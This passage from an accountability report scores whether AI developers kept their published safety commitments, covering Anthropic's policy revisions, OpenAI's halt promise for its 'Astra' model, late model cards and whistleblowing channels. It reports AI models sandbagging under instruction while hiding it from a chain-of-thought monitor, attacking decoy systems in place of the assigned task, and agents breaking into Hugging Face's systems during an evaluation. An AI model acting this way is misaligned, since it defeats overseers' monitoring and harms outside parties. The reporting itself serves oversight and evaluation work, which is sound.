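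The other threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set it at compressing two years of AI progress into one, a measure Anthropic had earlier used for a higher threshold called AI R&D-5. Version 3.1 specified that this meant overall AI progress, not the productivity of individual researchers. The difference is large because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed would bring roughly an 81-fold gain.

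In version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, Anthropic also decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they made progress much faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is because the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration.

The models were again close to the threshold when Anthropic made this revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She said that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, "dramatic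 acceleration" had already arrived.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. On 9 November, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but anyone checking a promise has to record which one it depends on.

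### Risk reports and self-graded goals

Version 3.0 replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, the company estimates the danger from all its public models and from internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must state whether it believes it has crossed each threshold and whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. It must also explain why the benefits justify any remaining risk. Anthropic could therefore admit in a risk report that it is proceeding despite a serious danger. Outsiders must review the report in some circumstances.

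Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety projects with target dates. Anthropic calls them public goals, "not hard commitments", and grades itself on them. Missing a goal is not a breach, but Anthropic promised to report whether it achieved its goals and to try not to lower one simply because it could not reach it. Anthropic keeps old versions on a public page, *Previous goals*, so outsiders can compare each grade with the original wording.

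| Goal | Original target date | Anthropic's grade | What a checker should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outsiders paid to look for them | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 | The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed 29 March 2026 | Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal, as the text allowed |
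| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed "as of" 8 July 2026 | The grade does not establish whether Anthropic met the date |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Completed 30 September 2026 | Anthropic moved the deadline ten days before it fell due |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October 2026 | Part of the work fell short of the plan |

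The first of these is a good model for self-grading. Anthropic stated the test in advance and reported results on eight questions against three generations of safeguards. Outsiders still have to trust the comparison, because Anthropic ran it and had published only a summary by October.

The security project is more ambiguous. Anthropic said it moved the deadline to spend the resources on a broader set of security improvements that it thought would do more good. That may have been the right priority, but a company can nearly always give a reason like this. The word "completed" on its own also doesn't show the delay of four and a half months.

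Anthropic retired the constitution goal after its target date had passed. It had tested its arguments for the models' good behaviour less extensively than planned. It had also begun checking samples of its training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so as a routine because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. In July it had already relaxed the 90-day deadline for updating the public constitution, which would now run from the deployment of a model trained on an internal change to the document rather than from the change itself. A checker using the six verdicts from earlier would mark at least one part of the goal as missed, although Anthropic labels the whole goal "retired".

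### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's policy has always contained some form of rival clause, which lets a developer relax a commitment because of what competitors do. The first version reserved it for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund point out that the second version broadened it considerably, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would make the case for regulation to the US government. Both versions started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could reduce, whereas since version 3.0 it has started from weaker ones and promised to add more in specified circumstances.

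An appendix to the current policy describes three such circumstances. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
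- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither of the first two duties applies in a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic then lacks a clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. A promise to delay would require the most sacrifice in that situation, and outsiders would learn the most about the company from it. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and version 3.1 added a reminder that it remains free to do so, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

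The appendix also depends on the reworded research threshold, so Anthropic changes when these duties begin whenever it edits the definition of dramatic acceleration. After the November 2026 announcement, the first half of the first condition may hold, since it includes models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. The outcome would then depend on Anthropic's evidence about its competitors, and outsiders cannot see most of that evidence.

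OpenAI's clause, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), resembles Anthropic's older one. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

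In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, a model reaches the top risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario, so a competitor that releases an equally helpful model can keep Meta's below that level. These companies also revise their policies, so a checker should use the version in force on the date in question.

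| Policy | What triggers the clause | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A clear lead, or strong safety measures at all close competitors | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if a comparison with rivals plays a major role | A risk report, including an analysis of competitors if Anthropic relies on one |
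| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | A competitor's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An acknowledgement of the change, and information showing that its safeguards remain stronger |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Other developers not adopting similar measures | The clause names nobody | Nothing specific to the clause |
| Meta (2025) | The same help being available elsewhere | Company leadership | Nothing specific to the clause |

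OpenAI's clause gives outsiders the most to check, because OpenAI would breach its commitment if it used the clause without disclosing it. Google DeepMind could rely on its clause without outsiders finding out. Meta doesn't have to invoke a clause at all, because a competitor's release can change the result of its risk assessment.

### The argument over version 3.0

The main defence of Anthropic's rewrite appeals to a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops alone gives up its position for little gain in safety. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, "has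 not yet arisen". Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they think the argument leaves out a benefit of pausing alone. A company that gave up a lot by pausing would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, which might move governments or competitors to act. Publishing a report that describes an unacceptable risk and then releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

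Anthropic also argues that the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company. Its post announcing version 3.0 cites RAND's finding that Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The finding supports Anthropic's claim about the highest levels, but it is weaker support for the change to Anthropic's security promises, because the standard Anthropic moved from those promises to its industry recommendations was Level 4.

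A third argument concerns measurement. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to give clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could neither establish nor rule out a dangerous ability. A large laboratory trial on biological risk did not settle the question either, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. This is good evidence that the thresholds failed to create agreement, but it is less clear why it counts against a pause, since Anthropic had handled earlier doubts by adding the safeguards as a precaution.

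Ambiguity did strengthen the company's motive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for the change, and the argument is persuasive. The new policy weakens that motive by requiring less, but does not remove it, because crossing the research threshold still obliges the company to delay in some circumstances.

The defenders and critics also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls the old pause commitments "implied", and the rival clause meant that they were never absolute. But the opening sentence of version 2.2 described a public commitment not to train or deploy, while the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. The defenders have a point about the wording,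 but a company that benefits from the plain reading of its headline promise bears some responsibility when people believe it.

Mowshowitz develops this last point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep the promise. But people had relied on it when making important decisions, and he argues that a company which withdraws a promise should be trusted less, even if it has strong reasons. Withdrawing a promise also harms others, because future agreements between AI companies, or between companies and governments, depend on such promises being believed. In a second post he describes version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

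That goes slightly too far, because the policy still includes definite promises that a checker can score, such as publishing risk reports on schedule and maintaining ASL-3 protections. But his description fits the parts that would constrain Anthropic most, and the company can amend any part of the policy.

Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, thinks such specific promises were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise openly. They prefer the last option because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little to the existing danger, even when they added a lot. They also value the new reports, particularly those on models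 that the public never sees.

They have three main reservations. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. It could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. If only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the added openness.

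Much of this dispute is about whether version 3.0 was wise, which is a separate question from whether Anthropic kept its word. Even a wise amendment can disappoint people who had reason to rely on the old text. On whether Anthropic kept its word, the previous section's verdict is still "withdrawn before it applied" if one accepts Anthropic's account of its models, and "cannot be determined" otherwise.

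### A test for amendments

Six questions help to separate a reasonable revision from an escape:

1. **Notice.** Did the company announce the change before it took effect, and did it state plainly what it was removing? Anthropic's rules allow it to publish a new version on the day it comes into force. It can do better: according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it told investors in late 2026 that it was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its models.
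2. **Closeness to the trigger.** How soon would the old promise have required something? The company's own forecasts and test results from just before the change are the best evidence.
3. **Direction.** Would the new text permit conduct that the old one ruled out? A single amendment can loosen one duty and tighten another, so each needs its own entry.
4. **Stated reason.** Does the reason explain this particular change, and would it hold if no model were near the threshold?
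5. **Reliance.** Did employees, customers, investors, lawmakers or other companies act on the old promise?
6. **Approval.** Did anyone outside the management team have to agree? Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because what matters most is how soon the promise would have applied and whether the change weakens it. Weakening a promise just before it applies has almost the same practical effect as breaking it. A company that does this needs a reason that would have been convincing a year earlier, and approval from people who do not gain from the release.

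The change to ASL-3 security in version 2.2 does badly on the two main questions. It narrowed the requirement eight days before the release of the first model that had to meet it. Anthropic's update page gave no earlier notice and described the change as a minor revision. Anthropic gave a specific reason, which was that few employees could steal a model and that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a flaw in the safeguards than through theft. This is a reasonable argument, but one thief who published the weights could also give many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could have made the same argument months earlier. Few outsiders are likely to have relied on the details of a security footnote, and the changelog doesn't show how closely the board examined the change. A checker should record a late narrowing with a plausible but incomplete explanation.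 It is unknown whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on the day of release, but if it could not, the amendment prevented a breach.

Removing the pause commitment was a much larger step, and Anthropic handled it more openly. It gave no advance notice, but it published its reasons on the day the change took effect and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. The change weakened limits on development but increased disclosure. Outsiders had relied heavily on Anthropic's policy. Other companies had modelled their own on it, and lawmakers had drawn on those policies. The approval rules gave the board the final decision and the Trust only a consulting role.

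It is harder to judge how close Anthropic was to the higher levels when it withdrew the promise. It wrote that it was acting before it reached them, and it had not declared any model to be past them. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the research threshold. This threshold is a reworded successor to AI R&D-5, which would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3 under version 2.2. The old and new definitions differ, and Anthropic based its announcement on expected models, so the announcement does not prove that the old promise would have forced a pause in November 2026. But it suggests that Anthropic withdrew the promise within a year of when it might have had to choose between pausing, using its exception and breaking the promise.

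## What developers did when commitments came due

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in its framework. OpenAI's promise to halt development at that point was still in force, so the company faced the choice that Anthropic's amendment had put off.

### OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet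 a Critical standard.

This is in addition to the safeguards that the framework requires while a Critical model is in development. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This was a forecast, so a scorer can't record a breach of it, but it explains why version 2 still lacked a Critical standard. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI did specify a response, the halt, but it didn't specify what would end the halt, and it would itself judge whether a new standard was good enough.

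OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. Its announcement the next day, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), listed stricter security controls and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, while work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, although the framework used the word "halt".

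On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but a significant number of workloads remained paused. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning.

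### Whether OpenAI halted

OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the promise applied only once Astra had reached the threshold, and before 1 September OpenAI knew only that it might have. But the clause depends on what a model can do, not on when OpenAI announces it, and the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that are only forecast to reach Critical. Letting a developer continue until it has confirmed a rating would also give it a reason to delay the confirmation.

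The other defence is that OpenAI had already specified an adequate standard by 7 August, when it announced isolated test environments, tighter network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard. This defence could be right, but OpenAI later wrote that it had held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their environment. That suggests it was still working out part of the standard in August, when smaller runs were continuing.

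The verdict on the halt is therefore "cannot be determined", though the public evidence leans towards a breach. OpenAI's internal records of when it approved its Critical standard and what Astra training it ran before then would settle the question.

The promise still seems to have influenced what OpenAI did. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. Some of this followed from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to "take action" if capabilities outran safety. That promise is looser than the one in the framework.

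### Whether the rules changed

OpenAI did not replace the text during those four weeks, as far as its announcements show. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a rewrite was in progress, and OpenAI wrote in a post that day, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". The September announcement uses the same two tests for a Critical rating, almost word for word. Neither it nor the release-day summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mentions a new version.

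This makes OpenAI's case easier to judge than Anthropic's, because OpenAI's promise was still in place when it applied. It also means that OpenAI reached Critical before making the update it had expected to make first. There is no sign that OpenAI used the framework's rival clause, since none of the August and September announcements contains the public acknowledgement the clause requires.

Later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release. It said these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that makes recommendations on safeguards. Version 2 of the framework makes that group responsible for assessing whether a deployment's safeguards are sufficient. The November wording may be looser only because it also covers earlier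 stages of research, but a checker should compare the two passages when OpenAI next revises the framework.

### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for this. The Safety Advisory Group reviews an internal report on the safeguards, including how well they work and how much risk remains, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes that report publicly, leaving out details that might help attackers, as the framework allows.

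Astra's published results show a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated High. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also based a test on the July break-in, giving models a very difficult task and decoy systems they could attack instead of solving it. Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

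These figures don't establish that the remaining risk was small enough. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests, although it has further protections in normal use, including classifiers for detecting misuse. The decoy result is encouraging but comes from a single simulated setting. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

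A harder problem is that Astra is better than Sol at hiding what it is doing. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this, a monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance if Astra attempted it.

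This matters for the commitments because the thresholds rely on tests, and a model that underperforms unnoticed could be rated below a threshold it has crossed. The evidence concerns what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did better in some tests, catching every attack on the decoys. But if a High or Critical model is able and inclined to undermine its safeguards, the framework's listed response is to require a safety argument that holds up despite this. It is not public whether the internal report contains such an argument for Astra.

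Outside testing of Astra was partial. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not test whether Astra would use them to do so, and had too little time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent. The security company Irregular tested Astra's ability to attack. Neither result is an independent judgement that the safeguards were sufficient, so the verdict on this promise is also "cannot be determined".

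OpenAI did keep its promise to publish. For major deployments, the framework commits it to releasing the scope of its tests, the results for each risk category, its reasons for deploying and information about safeguards. OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release.

OpenAI also deserves some credit for declaring the threshold crossed, because the evidence left room for argument. In OpenAI's own laboratory, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser build that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and a company determined to avoid the rating could have relied on that result. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the declaration brought extra burdens, including safeguards that might interrupt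 customers' legitimate work. But a Critical rating also advertises how powerful a model is, which gave OpenAI some incentive to declare it.

### Ratings that did not require a halt

OpenAI placed Astra below two other thresholds. One is Critical for biological and chemical risk, which would also have required a halt. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of the four tests OpenAI uses for this level. On one, which involves predicting how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained to refuse less scored 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI chose that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said it was difficult to set. The commitment to halt at this level is therefore rated "not yet triggered", based on OpenAI's own tests and thresholds.

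The other is High for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Astra solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's research, below the company's threshold. OpenAI had little to gain from a low rating here, because a High rating would have required only High security controls, and Astra's cybersecurity rating already required at least those.

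Developers have been more willing to declare that a model has reached a threshold when they could then add safeguards and release it. In June 2025 OpenAI said it was preparing for models approaching the High level in biology. The following month it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, with that rating and the safeguards for it. OpenAI had no proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but adopted the rating as a precaution. It did the same for Astra, which exceeded the threshold on three of four biology tests, two of which may have become too easy to tell strong models apart. OpenAI kept the checkable part of its promise, which was to add the safeguards before release.

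OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a watchdog's allegation, which OpenAI disputes, that the company broke its own commitments when it released the model.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in what the High rating covers. The framework warns that models rated High might get past sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. It requires protection against misaligned behaviour (actions that go against the developer's intentions), but only for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI wrote in August that it had not applied its monitoring to every training run and every use of a model with tools. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Even if the model involved was rated High, OpenAI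 broke its commitment only if an evaluation counts as an internal deployment, which the framework leaves unclear.

The best-known promise of this kind is Anthropic's commitment to apply stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated these safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model could provide such help, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous biological questions and answers, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

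The verdict is "kept" under the policy in force that day. Anthropic had narrowed the policy's security standard eight days earlier, and whether it would have met the previous version "cannot be determined". The amendment did not change the safeguards against misuse.

### A fifth of the computing power, and time to test

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly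 refused its requests.

The wording makes this promise hard to score. The 20% refers to the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company adds capacity. If OpenAI had secured 100 units then and has 1,000 now, the promise covers 20 units, or 2% of the current total. The wording also leaves open whether the team should have had a fifth of the 2023 capacity throughout, or a total amount that OpenAI could supply mostly at the end.

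The verdict is "cannot be determined" because the four years run until July 2027, OpenAI could in principle count alignment work by other teams, and it has never published an account of the spending. The reports and the closure of the team still count heavily against the company. A promise with a yearly amount and an annual statement would have been much easier to check.

The second complaint is that OpenAI has shortened its safety tests. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed testing of GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months now sometimes got days. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

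Neither report establishes a breach, because OpenAI had not promised a minimum testing time. Version 2 of its framework, published days after the second report, calls for automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with more intensive investigations when the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. Automated tests can be both quick and good, but speed matters to other promises because a rushed test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

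### Late and missing safety reports

Promises to publish are much easier to check, and developers have often kept them late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

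Google's answer doesn't address the delay. Still, the lawmakers chose a weak text, because the Seoul commitments include a promise of openness but no deadline for publishing. The White House promise to report on new models is more relevant. It has no deadline either, but the fairest verdict is that Google kept it late, because anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro by the end of March, whatever Google called the release. If a label were enough to postpone the report, a company could postpone it for as long as it liked.

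OpenAI similarly launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. It then released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would publish its findings with each frontier model release.

The explanation for GPT-4.1 is plausible, because OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models and the White House promise covered only models more powerful than those already available. The verdict is therefore "not yet triggered". But the framework leaves doubtful cases to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, so the company decides which of its models need a report. Outsiders could check these decisions if OpenAI published its reason for leaving a model out.

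xAI missed more than one date. At Seoul it had promised a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. It published a draft that day, but the draft applied only to future models that it was not yet developing. xAI said it would issue a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May without an explanation, and the final framework appeared on 20 August. A draft that covers none of a company's existing models hardly fulfils the Seoul promise, so the verdict for both dates is "kept late".

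xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, on 9 July, after the missed deadline but before the final framework. The model card also appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The Seoul text again sets no date for such a report, but a scorer who treats the release as the deadline should record it as "kept late". This delay did more harm than a late policy document, because customers and researchers had to judge a new frontier model without its developer's account of the risks.

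### The record so far

| Promise | Date due | What the developer did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: halt development at Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified a standard | 7 August 2026, or 1 September if the formal rating counts | Paused some Astra work and continued the rest | Cannot be determined |
| OpenAI: sufficiently minimise the risk before releasing a Critical model | 3 September 2026 | Added safeguards and published a summary | Cannot be determined |
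| OpenAI: publish test results and safeguards for Astra | 3 September 2026 | Published the system card on release | Kept |
| OpenAI: add High safeguards for biological risk before release | July 2025 | Added them as a precaution | Kept |
| Anthropic: apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model that needs them | 22 May 2025 | Activated them on release, as a precaution | Kept, under the text then in force |
| Anthropic: complete full testing within three months | 2024 | Finished three days late | Kept late |
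| OpenAI: give superalignment 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | Disbanded the team in May 2024 | Cannot be determined |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Published the card on 16 April | Kept late |
| OpenAI: report on deep research | 2 February 2025 | Published the card on 25 February | Kept late |
| OpenAI: report on GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Published no card | Not yet triggered, if OpenAI's classification is right |
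| xAI: publish a safety framework | 10 February 2025 | Published a draft that day and the final text on 20 August | Kept late |
| xAI: revise the draft within three months | May 2025 | Published the revision on 20 August | Kept late |
| xAI: report on Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Published the card on 20 August | Kept late |

For the reports on individual models, the date due is the release date, because the promises themselves give none.

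Developers most often kept promises to add safeguards when they could still release the model. They usually kept promises to publish too, but often weeks or months late. None of the promises to stop work or hand over a large share of resources has a clear verdict of "kept". These promises require the biggest sacrifices and are also the hardest for outsiders to check, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the companies' conduct and how much from missing evidence. The cases are also not a random sample, since a missing report is easier to notice than a skipped test.

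## Breaches reported from inside and breaches nobody reports

Anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its system card, but outsiders cannot see whether a company's safeguards were running on a given day, whether its staff carried out a promised test properly, or how it divided its computing power. Evidence about commitments like these has to come from the company, its staff, or an outsider the company has let in.

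### Reporting by staff

Anthropic has had an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its RSP since 2024, and it published the channel's rules in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such rules, explains how the channel works. Employees and board members can submit reports through an outside company's software. The channel also seems to be open to organisations that test Anthropic's models. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's conduct. Version 2.2 of the RSP, in force at the time, required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases. In early 2026 Anthropic added further channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful when the policy's wording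 is ambiguous.

The main weakness is that reports go to senior management. When Anthropic published the rules, its Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer and so had a stake in the work that staff might complain about. The rules cover only the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after criticism of agreements that restricted what departing staff could say about the company. By December 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments of theirs. A policy describes how a reporting channel should work but doesn't show whether staff trust it, so AIWI wants companies to also publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and the rate of retaliation. No AI company was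 doing this regularly. Anthropic had committed to monitoring its system, with internal and external reviews, but had not explained what it would measure.

Staff have reason to be cautious about reporting problems internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had first reported the problem internally, compared with 95% in the retaliation cases the regulator documented. The two figures describe different groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. Part of the difference may be because a company can't easily punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

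An employee who gets no answer can go to a regulator or the press. Most of the evidence on OpenAI's superalignment promise came from insiders in this way. Jan Leike complained under his own name, but only in general terms. *Fortune*'s anonymous sources were more specific, and the two accounts support each other. A checker should ask whether the source saw the events directly, whether documents support the account, and whether the company denied the specific claim or only the general impression. Legal protection for whistleblowers affects how much of this evidence appears, but it often doesn't cover reports of broken voluntary promises.

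Staff can report only what they notice. They are most likely to expose a deliberate breach that several people have discussed, such as a decision to skip a test, and much less likely to report that someone has accidentally switched off a safeguard.

### Late tests and missing filters at Anthropic

Anthropic first published a list of its own lapses in October 2024. One was finishing tests three days late. It said its teams had used the extra time to improve how they drew out the models' abilities. It had also replaced the autonomy tests specified in its safety policy with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

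The other two lapses mattered more for safety. Some tests left out techniques such as letting a model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts, so the models could have appeared weaker than they were. Anthropic had judged the sixfold margin in one domain from observation and rough predictions instead of suitable tests.

Anthropic wrote that it had fallen short of "the full letter" of its requirements, but did not call any of these lapses a breach. By the verdicts used earlier, Anthropic "breached" its promise about the margin, and whether it followed the ambiguous rule on autonomy tasks "cannot be determined". Anthropic also concluded that it needed to track its compliance better, but a much larger lapse began seven months later.

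Like other developers, Anthropic pays outside workers to converse with its models and rate the answers, and trains on the results. From May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each on average.

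The cause was that the traffic carried a flag Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so the conversations never reached the company's review systems. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic conceded that a vendor could probably have hired such a person, for instance to do red-teaming.

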